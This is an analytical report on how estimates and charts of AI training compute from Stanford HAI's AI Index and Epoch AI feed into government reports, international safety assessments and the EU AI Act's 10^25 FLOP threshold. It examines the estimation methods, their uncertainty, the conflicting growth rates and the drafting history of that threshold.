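# How charts of AI progress reach laws, testimony and government reports

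## The trackers, their charts and the routes into public documents

Officials who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need to know how fast the technology is moving, and much of their information comes from outside government. It often comes as a chart showing the computing that went into each new AI model, the cost of training it, or its score on a test. Two organisations publish many of these charts. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) issues an annual report called the AI Index, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps public databases of AI models. Their figures appear in guidance on the European Union's AI Act, in American bills and hearings, in British government papers and in international scientific assessments.

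### The AI Index and Epoch AI

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Stanford HAI published the ninth edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), in April 2026. Its chapters range from research and technical performance to the economy, policy and public opinion, and its editors list policymakers first among its intended readers. Academics make up most of the steering committee, which also has members from Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

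Epoch AI says it was founded in 2021. Its impact report for 2025 lists 21 full-time staff and $5 million in spending (Epoch AI, 2026). Part of its income comes from commissions, including some from companies whose models it charts. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark, Google DeepMind a report on AI in 2030, and xAI an evaluation of its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI publishes a list of its funders and clients.

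The AI Index takes much of its data on AI models from Epoch AI. Charts based on that data credit Epoch as the source and the Index as the chart's maker. In 2025 the Index also commissioned short analyses from Epoch. A government paper that cites both organisations for the growth of training compute may therefore rely on a single set of estimates.

### What the charts count

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers using a large body of data. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Laws state training compute in FLOP. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The AI Index plots training compute in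 petaFLOP, units of 10^15 operations, so readers comparing its chart with the Act need to convert the Act's threshold to 10 billion petaFLOP.

Many of the charts cover only "notable" models. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is more). A model also qualifies if it is historically significant or if it set the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score models). Epoch's staff may add other models at their discretion. The definition is not entirely stable, since Epoch AI's general description of the database still gives a threshold of 1,000 citations. According to Epoch AI's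 *Records*, the database holds 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable. It has a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731, or 38 per cent.

*Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of Stanford HAI's latest Index, describes Epoch's dataset as a manual selection and "not a census of all AI models". It adds that Epoch keeps entering old models as well as new ones, so totals change between editions. A chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) adds up to 61 notable models for 2024, while a chart in the 2026 edition shows 98 for that year and 95 for 2025. Comparing the new 95 with the old 61 would suggest growth of more than half, but the 2026 edition shows a slight fall.

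### The logarithmic axis

Training compute has grown too much to show usefully on an ordinary axis, so the Index and Epoch plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. In the 2026 Index, the chart of training compute by sector runs from one millionth of a petaFLOP to one trillion petaFLOP, a range of eighteen powers of ten.

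The logarithmic axis makes large differences look small. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much, for Grok-3, a later model from xAI. If the chart is 18 centimetres tall, the two points are 1.3 centimetres apart vertically, so Grok-3 looks like a modest step beyond GPT-4. On an ordinary axis of the same height, with Grok-3 at the top, GPT-4 would sit 8 millimetres above the bottom and most earlier models would merge with the baseline. Growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line on the logarithmic chart, and a reader who mistakes that line for growth by a constant amount will badly underestimate it.

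The axis also makes errors look smaller. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three moves a point by only half a centimetre on the same chart. Such errors hardly affect the slope across all the points, since errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but they can put a particular model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers seldom publish a figure for training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. One counts the operations that the model's design and data imply:

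Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The formula counts only "active" parameters because some designs, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. If the developer passes the same data through the model several times, the formula counts every pass.

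Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta disclosed what the formula needs. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch's entry in *Compute-intensive models* gives the sum:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The simple formula leaves out the operations by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage, and the computation these require rises with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, compared the formula with a detailed count that includes them. The detailed count came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 per cent. The gap was small because most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens and only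 some 5 per cent used very long ones. Both results are far above the EU's threshold, so the choice of formula has no legal consequence for this model. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

The other method starts from the machines:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent.

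Llama 3.1 405B is a rough check here too. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, that cluster would take 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for a leading model. It would take 134 days at 20 per cent and 45 days at 60 per cent. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can therefore misestimate the number of operations by a factor of two or more in either direction.

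This explains a disagreement over which method is better. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually contains that guess. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, because a company knows its own utilisation, the method works whatever the training technique, and the company need not reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. They also recommend checking the two methods against each other, and cite earlier work in which the results typically agreed within a factor of two. They caution that both methods yield approximations even with full information, and that a rule that relies on them may need a margin of error.

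### Closed models and the size of the uncertainty

The inputs to both formulas are missing for many of the models that interest legislators most. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch's staff then estimate training compute from whatever other evidence is available. For GPT-4, they relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, starting from Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

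When it lacks more direct evidence, Epoch AI infers a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its staff fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and read off the compute that matches the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. In tests on models with known compute, the method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

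Epoch does not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which use additional computing while they answer. For several of these it offers only a judgement that training probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The method's estimates also cannot be used to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because those scores were used to produce them, and Epoch advises users to filter them out of any such analysis.

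Epoch attaches a confidence label to nearly every record. There should be a 90 per cent probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the stated one for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate in its documentation. Taken literally, that label puts the model's training compute between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch gives the same estimate the milder label "low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so how firm the number looks depends on which of the two a reader sees.

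Charts and reports that use the data tend to shorten or omit these warnings. Epoch's interactive chart marks each model that has a speculative estimate with a small question mark. The 2026 Index has a footnote on how Epoch makes its estimates, but it leaves out the factors of 3, 10 and 31. The chart in the Index's 2025 policy summary has labelled points for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, and the accompanying text gives no error range.

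### How the figures reach officials

Direct citation is the easiest route to trace because it gives the document, the date and usually the figure, while most other routes leave less information. For example, the US Federal Reserve published a note on AI competition among advanced economies in October 2025, and Epoch AI counts it among the year's notable mentions of its work.

Charts also enter public documents through hearings. A witness can include a chart in written testimony, which becomes part of an official record once the committee prints it. The witness chooses the chart, and it can enter the record without any legislator checking it, agreeing with it or even reading it.

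Briefings and consultations leave far fewer written records. In its impact report, Epoch lists the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates as clients for paid consultations. Under unpaid work, it lists briefings to members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, to congressional staff and to the UK's AI directorate. Epoch does not record there what the officials asked or which charts they saw. Such a meeting could arguably shape a decision without leading to a citation, so citation counts may understate influence as well as overstate it.

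The people who make the charts sometimes help write official studies. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, co-wrote the JRC's study of compute thresholds with three others. The JRC published it as the work of outside experts, with a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The pool of experts behind it began work in September 2024, a month after the AI Act took effect. The study came too late to affect the choice of 10^25 as the threshold, but it could inform how officials apply it.

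At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's charts of training compute and benchmark scores bring the trackers' data to many governments at once.

Stanford HAI also summarises the Index for policymakers. Its policy highlights of 2025, described as a "selective summary", condense the Index into four themes and twelve charts, three of which use Epoch's data. Condensing can change what a number refers to. The highlights use Epoch's count of 40 notable American models to support a sentence about "top AI models", although a model can be notable for its citations or its number of users. The 2026 edition contains a similar slip. The chapter reports that industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models, but Stanford HAI's list of main takeaways changes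 this to "notable frontier models". Epoch defines frontier models separately, by their rank in training compute.

Figures can also be inconsistent within one edition of the Index. The separately published chapter states that GPT-4o's annual water use may exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people, while the takeaways of the full report give the figure as 1.2 million. Two officials could each quote the same edition accurately and differ by a factor of ten.

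Our World in Data, a website that presents statistics for a general audience, republishes Epoch's training figures in a chart titled *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. The credit line names Epoch, "with major processing by Our World in Data". The website uses "processing" for anything from converting units and standardising country names to calculating new indicators, so the phrase alone does not show that anyone altered the estimates. The chart's subtitle describes their uncertainty only with the words "albeit with some uncertainty". A government paper that takes the chart from the website may credit the website rather than Epoch, and readers would then have to trace the figures back through the website to find Epoch's confidence labels.

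### Cited, used, decisive

A figure can appear in a public document without having affected the decision the document describes. We therefore distinguish three levels of use, each of which requires different evidence.

A figure is *cited* when the document shows it or names its source. Readers can check this from the document alone, by looking for a footnote, a credit line or a reproduced chart.

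A figure is *used* when it forms part of a calculation or an argument, so that something else in the document would have to change if the figure were removed. Erben and colleagues, for instance, used Epoch's data to calculate how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by given dates, and the projection could not have been made without that data. A chart that only illustrates a paragraph on rapid progress is not used in this sense, because removing it would leave the argument unchanged.

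A figure is *decisive* when the record shows that the decision-makers saw it before they chose and that their choice depended on it. This requires evidence about the decision itself, such as a drafting paper, an impact assessment, the minutes of a negotiation or an account by someone who took part. A match between a threshold and a point on a chart is far from enough, because 10^25 is a round number that people could have arrived at in several ways.

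Public claims about the trackers often blur these levels. Epoch AI's impact report lists selected mentions to illustrate its "influence in the AI discourse", a claim about what people discuss that leaves open what they decided. Websites often go further and credit Epoch's data with the legal thresholds themselves. *Epoch AI Compute Trends*, an entry in an online catalogue of datasets, describes the data as "referenced in EU AI Act for compute thresholds" but cites no article, recital or drafting record. The catalogue's editors warn that some of their annotations are AI-generated and that they are still verifying them.

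## The growth curve of training compute in British and international reports

Governments usually see training compute as a rising line on a chart, and they take the growth rate from its slope. Researchers have published several different estimates of that rate since 2018. The estimates look fairly close when expressed as doubling times, but the differences compound every year, so a projection to 2030 depends heavily on which rate it uses.

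### OpenAI's rate and its revision

Later studies of the growth of training compute start from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train 15 AI systems and found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. The chart's vertical axis was logarithmic and ran from 10^-4 to 10^4 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

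AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces an earlier version of OpenAI's text on its page *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. This version gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and includes the chart's original caption, which describes the points as "selected results". Each result had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time and come with enough information to estimate that compute. The trend line therefore described some of the largest published runs and left out any whose developers had disclosed too little. Two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in a guest post for AI Impacts that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable.

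In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis of training compute with 123 systems dating back to 1952. Across the 98 systems from 2010 onwards, compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a range of 5.0 to 6.2 months. Growth before 2010 was much slower and roughly followed Moore's law. The paper gives the doubling time for that earlier period as 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the results and 18 in the conclusion.

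Sevilla and colleagues also split the recent systems into two groups. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train systems with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries. Training compute for sixteen such systems followed a separate trend, doubling only every 9.9 months, with a range of 7.7 to 17.1. This helps to explain OpenAI's faster rate, because a single line from ordinary systems in 2012 to the much larger ones in 2017 is steeper than the line through either group. The explanation is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between the groups. They had first chosen the large systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off.

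Lohn and Musser still used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to project training costs in a 2022 report, which Sevilla and colleagues mention. They concluded that growth was unsustainable and might already be slowing. Their conclusion may also hold at a lower growth rate, but costs would become prohibitive considerably later. An increase in compute that takes five years at OpenAI's rate takes almost nine if compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, later estimated that compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year.

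The annual growth factor is 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The table shows this factor for the main rates.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Over five years | Over ten years | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 205,000 times | 42 billion times | OpenAI |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | 3,100 times | 9.8 million times | Epoch AI, upper figure |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Epoch AI, lower figure |
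| 9.9 months | 2.3 times | 67 times | 4,500 times | Sevilla and colleagues, large systems only |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 6 times | 32 times | Moore's law |

Over five years, OpenAI's rate gives about 200 times as much growth as a six-month doubling time. Even the small difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth changes the five-year result by a factor of three.

### The British paper of 2023

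The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* served as background for the Bletchley summit. One of its footnotes cites OpenAI's analysis, but only for the general idea that AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. The main text states that training compute had grown over the past decade "by a factor of 55 million", citing Sevilla and colleagues and a study of training costs in a footnote.

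That factor is hard to reconcile with the trend that Sevilla and colleagues found. Doubling every 5.6 months for ten years gives an increase of 2.8 million times, about a twentieth of the British figure. According to the paper's next footnote, spending on compute had tripled each year (growth of 200 per cent), while the cost of compute fell by about 30 per cent a year. Together these rates imply growth of 4.3 times a year, or a similar total of about 2 million times in a decade. A factor of 55 million would require growth of almost six times a year.

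The rest of the sentence suggests where the extra growth comes from. It compares "systems trained by single researchers at the cost of a few pounds" with later systems that companies trained on large clusters for many millions. The factor therefore includes both the general growth of AI systems and the widening gap between ordinary systems and the largest. It may well be correct for the two systems compared, but it is not a growth rate for any one kind of system, and an official who used it to project the next decade would overestimate growth.

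The paper's chart of training compute shows only OpenAI's GPT models from 2018 to 2023. Its credit reads only "Epoch", with no date or dataset version, so readers cannot tell which edition of the estimates the chart shows. The written description for readers who cannot see the chart states that compute is increasing exponentially but gives no values.

A footnote to the caption adds a mistake about units. It defines FLOP/S as floating-point operations per second, a measure of a computer's performance, but training compute is the total number of operations. A reader who relied on the footnote would conclude that OpenAI's computers had become faster, when the company could also have raised the total by using more chips or running them for longer.

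The UK government was fairly careful about the future. Its paper described continued rapid progress as likely for several years, and added that developers would probably need new approaches to keep scaling at the same rate beyond 2030. According to a supporting footnote, the compute for GPT-4 reportedly cost $50 million, spending was tripling each year, and seven more years of that growth would bring the cost of one training run to $150 billion. Tripling $50 million seven times gives $109 billion, so the footnote probably relies on an unrounded rate. The main text refers to "hundreds of billions of pounds", although $150 billion was only about £120 billion at the time. An eighth year of tripling would bring the cost into that range, and the text does refer to the period after 2030, but the wording still enlarges a figure that was already rounded up.

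The cost trend counts as used, in the sense defined earlier, because the paper's claim about 2030 rests partly on it. The GPT chart only illustrates a passage on the link between scale and performance, which would hold without it. The paper is not enough to count either as decisive, because it carries a notice that it does not represent a policy position of the government.

### Charts and captions in the international reports

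The summit's first international report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared in May 2024 and gave the growth of training compute for "state-of-the-art" models as approximately fourfold a year. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave the same rate in January 2025. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, raised the figure to about fivefold a year.

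Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who co-wrote *Compute Trends*, belonged to the writing group for the 2026 edition, and two of his five co-authors, Jaime Sevilla and Marius Hobbhahn, were informal reviewers. Their involvement should have made simple misreadings less likely, but it also means that some reviewers of the curve had helped draw it.

The two editions describe different models, so their rates alone do not show that growth accelerated from four to five times a year, as an official comparing them might conclude. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues apply their rate to "the most compute-intensive models", and their chart shows "leading AI models" from 2012 to 2025. The 2025 edition's chart covers "notable" machine learning systems over a longer period, a much wider group that includes many models of modest size.

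The text of the 2025 report also switches between groups of models. One heading attributes growth of four times a year to "flagship" models. The text beneath it gives the six-month doubling time as an average for machine learning models, and a later paragraph applies the fourfold rate to notable systems since 2010. The executive summary applies the same rate to state-of-the-art models. Someone who read only the summary would think the rate described the frontier, but part of the evidence for it comes from the wider group.

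The distinction affects the numbers. According to the same passage, notable models in 2010 used about ten billion times less compute than the largest models in 2023. Growth of four times a year over those 13 years gives a factor of 67 million, about 150 times smaller. As in the British paper, the comparison starts with ordinary systems and ends with the largest. The 2026 edition is clearly better on this point because it uses the most compute-intensive models throughout. Its rate for them is still more than double the 2.3-fold annual growth that Sevilla and colleagues found for large systems up to 2022, so the growth rate at the frontier evidently depends a good deal on the years covered and on which models count as large.

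The 2025 edition gives more information about the uncertainty of individual estimates. According to its chart's caption, the estimates should be accurate within a factor of two, or within a factor of five for recent undisclosed models such as GPT-4. Few published versions of the curve include such a statement next to the points. The margin for GPT-4 still looks too narrow, because Epoch's "speculative" label for the model allows a factor of about 31. A factor of five around Epoch's central estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range of 4 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^26.

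The 2026 caption gives no margin of error. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP, and "likely" is the only sign that the points are estimates. Neither executive summary mentions the errors in individual estimates, although the 2025 one introduces the growth rate with "according to recent estimates". The omission matters most when someone picks out a single model from the chart.

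A logarithmic axis also makes the difference between the competing rates look small. If each factor of ten takes up one centimetre, a line for fourfold annual growth rises 3.0 centimetres over five years, and a line for fivefold growth rises 3.5. A reader could easily fit either line to the same scatter of points, but the half-centimetre gap between them represents a threefold difference in compute. A line for OpenAI's rate would rise only 5.3 centimetres, although it ends at 200 times as much compute as the fourfold line.

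### From past trend to forecast

All three international reports extend the curve into the future, but only conditionally. The interim report projected that if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023. Fourfold annual growth over three years gives a factor of 64, near the middle of that range. The ends of the range correspond to growth of 3.4 and 4.6 times a year, so the projection allowed for some error in the rate. The executive summary presented the projection alongside possible bottlenecks in data, chips, capital spending and local energy supply.

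The 2025 edition replaced the earlier range with its upper end, "roughly 100x", although the annual growth rate had not changed. It also added a projection of 10,000 times by 2030. Both multiples appear in the executive summary, measured from the most compute-intensive models of 2023, and in the body, measured from GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026 gives a factor of about 180, and starting at the end of 2023 gives 64. "Roughly 100" is a fair rounding of both, but without the range readers can't see how wide the uncertainty is.

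The 2025 executive summary preserves the main caveats better than it does the range. It includes both the condition that trends continue and the list of bottlenecks. The summary at the head of the chapter goes further, describing continued growth as likely feasible but "not guaranteed" and saying that the current pace will probably become infeasible after the 2020s. The executive summary largely omits the body's doubt about whether the economic returns would justify the expense of such large training runs. It lists capital among the bottlenecks, but that covers only part of the doubt.

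The 2026 edition gives three figures for growth to 2030, and they are hard to reconcile. In the body, Bengio and colleagues calculate that five times a year would give the largest models roughly 3,000 times today's compute, which is five years of compounding. The box of key information at the start of the same chapter has 125-fold growth by 2030, which corresponds to only three years at that rate. A technical supplement states that existing growth rates imply 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. If we take Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as the size of a leading run in 2025, the three figures imply very different training runs in 2030:

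- 125 times a leading run of 2025 is 5.8 × 10^28 FLOP.
- 10,000 times GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP.
- 3,000 times a leading run of 2025 is 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP.

An official who reads only the key information takes away the lowest figure. The highest, which appears in the body, is 24 times as large.

The cost of such runs suggests which figure is more realistic. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million. According to the 2025 edition, the compute that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, or about 4.5-fold over five years. If that continues, a run with 125 times the compute would cost about $14 billion, and a run with 3,000 times the compute about $335 billion. The 2026 edition projects a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation of models. On these assumptions, the smaller multiple looks demanding but conceivable, while the larger would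 require one company to spend on a single run more than twice the sum that the British paper had used to show the limits of scaling. Assuming that the trend will continue to 2030 is therefore a much bigger assumption than the straight line on the chart suggests.

The same edition's efficiency projections have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, but write that progress at the upper bound would allow equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Even four years of sixfold improvement would reduce the compute needed by a factor of almost 1,300. A reduction of 10 to 100 times is closer to what progress near the bottom of the range would produce.

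The 2026 edition deals better with the broader uncertainty. Unlike both earlier reports, it gives no multiple for future training compute in its executive summary. The summary describes the path to 2030 as uncertain, and the body names investment as a major unknown. The body also presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from a halt in progress to a dramatic acceleration, and treats all four as plausible. The growth curve supports the scenario in which rapid progress continues, but policymakers who read the whole chapter will also see the other three.

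### GPT-5 and computing outside the curve

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a problem for anyone who reads the curve as a forecast of each new model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier. Bengio and colleagues accept this as likely and note that GPT-5 still outperforms GPT-4.5 on various benchmarks. They cite this as an example of improving efficiency but do not discuss what it means for the growth trend.

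An updated version of the British chart, which followed only OpenAI's GPT models, would probably end with a fall. The chart in the 2026 edition is less sensitive to one company's choices because it covers leading models from all developers, and Grok-3 was already well above 10^26 FLOP. A line through record training runs can flatten but not fall, because a new model trained with less compute leaves the old record in place. Such a line therefore does not show a company's decision to train its flagship with less compute, even when other companies might copy that decision.

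OpenAI's decision fits a broader change in how developers improve their models. Most gains used to come from pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability improvements since the January 2025 edition have come increasingly from post-training, which refines the model afterwards, and from extra computing while the model answers. They list this among the key developments at the front of the report. They also state that more compute for initial training continues to improve models, so they do not dismiss the training-compute curve. Their other evidence is mixed. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and its size and training compute.

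The compute chart does not reflect the change because it leaves out the compute used to answer users' requests after training. A separate chart in the 2026 edition shows that one model, s1, scores higher on mathematics and science questions when it uses more compute to answer them. No chart in the chapter combines the compute used for training with the compute used to answer requests. Combining them would be difficult because the latter depends on how people use the model and continues for as long as the model is in service. The curve also covers only the training of finished models, although Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development.

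Even without extra compute at the time of use, improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities by more than the chart shows. The 2025 report describes a review of 16 such techniques. They generally required less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and improved capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in training resources would have. A model could therefore gain the equivalent of about 14 months of growth in training compute, at four times a year, without its point visibly moving on a logarithmic chart.

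The most recent part of the curve is also the hardest to check, because there are few public estimates for the closed models of 2026. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of public information as one of the main gaps in the evidence on how developers build general-purpose AI. A hundred times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the 2025 edition projected training runs of that size by the end of 2026. This is the first of the projections to fall due, and if a company reaches that level without disclosing it, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the projection came true.

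## How the EU arrived at 10^25 operations

A growth curve doesn't show where models become risky, so legislators who want to regulate by training compute have to choose a threshold. The European Union chose 10^25 FLOP for its AI Act in December 2023. A draft from late November had set the threshold ten times higher, and none of the public drafts gives a reason for either number.

### What Article 51 does with the number

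Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No agreed test for such capabilities exists, so Article 51(2) instead presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. Once its model meets the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the EU AI Office. It can then argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

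Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of business users.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

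Recital 111 describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities and calls for an "initial threshold", which the Commission should adjust over time. (Recitals set out the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but impose no duties.) Recital 111 does not contain the figure 10^25 or refer to any dataset. It therefore gives a reason for measuring compute, but not for setting the threshold at 10^25 rather than 10^24 or 10^26.

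The quantity in the Act also differs slightly from the one on the trackers' charts. Recital 111 counts the computation for all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Act's definition of a floating-point operation covers any "mathematical operation or assignment", which includes storing a value, while the standard formulas count only multiplications and additions. Both differences make the legal total larger than a tracker's estimate, though probably not by much for a model from 2023.

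### From 10^26 to 10^25

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but a compute threshold came up only in the last months of the negotiations. The Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models, then the usual term for large models that can serve many purposes. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Neither had proposed a threshold based on training compute in its original negotiating position.

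By the autumn of 2023, the negotiators were considering extra duties for only the largest models. Gulf News reported that they had backed such a plan for systems like GPT-4 before there was a written draft of it. In an informal position paper that October, Google (2023) called threshold criteria based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable, so compute was evidently already under discussion.

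France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November to prevent the dispute from derailing the whole Act, according to *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023).

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a note that Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. The attached draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities above "10~26" FLOP, probably a typing error for 10^26. It also presumed that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market. When the ambassadors discussed foundation models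 on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

The figure had changed by 6 December, when the Parliament, the Council and the Commission began their final negotiation, or trilogue. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked draft with that date in its file name, has 10^25 in the same clause. The next day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, with 10^25 as the threshold. They agreed on the whole Act late on 8 December.

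| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Quantity | Compute used for training | Cumulative compute used for training | Cumulative compute used for training |
| 10,000 business users | A separate test | One criterion for designation | One criterion for designation |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |

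The third row suggests a reason for lowering the threshold. The November draft required developers to notify the Commission if their model met either the capability test or the market impact test, so a popular model could have entered the category without passing 10^26. The December draft removed the market impact test and left compute as the only automatic route. At 10^26, probably no model would have qualified by that route at first, because no known model had used so much compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 solved this problem, but the drafts do not record whether the negotiators lowered it for this reason.

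The drafters worked quickly and left a faulty cross-reference in the December draft. The clause on designation still compares a model with "points a) and b)", although point b) had by then become the designation clause itself.

### What each threshold would have caught

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) just before the final trilogue. The study described the thresholds as hotly debated, with figures from 10^21 to 10^26. It counted no models above 10^26 FLOP, two between 10^25 and 10^26, and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. It attributed the top two to OpenAI and Inflection, a smaller American company, with Inflection's marked "tbc" (to be confirmed).

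A negotiator who wanted a category that was small but not empty would have seen 10^25 as the obvious choice from that table. But the study concluded that the EU could safely impose stricter duties from 10^24 upwards, and a footnote criticised "unreasonably high thresholds". Its main subject was the cost of complying with the Parliament's stricter proposal, which it estimated at 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model of 10^24 FLOP and 0.42 per cent at 10^25.

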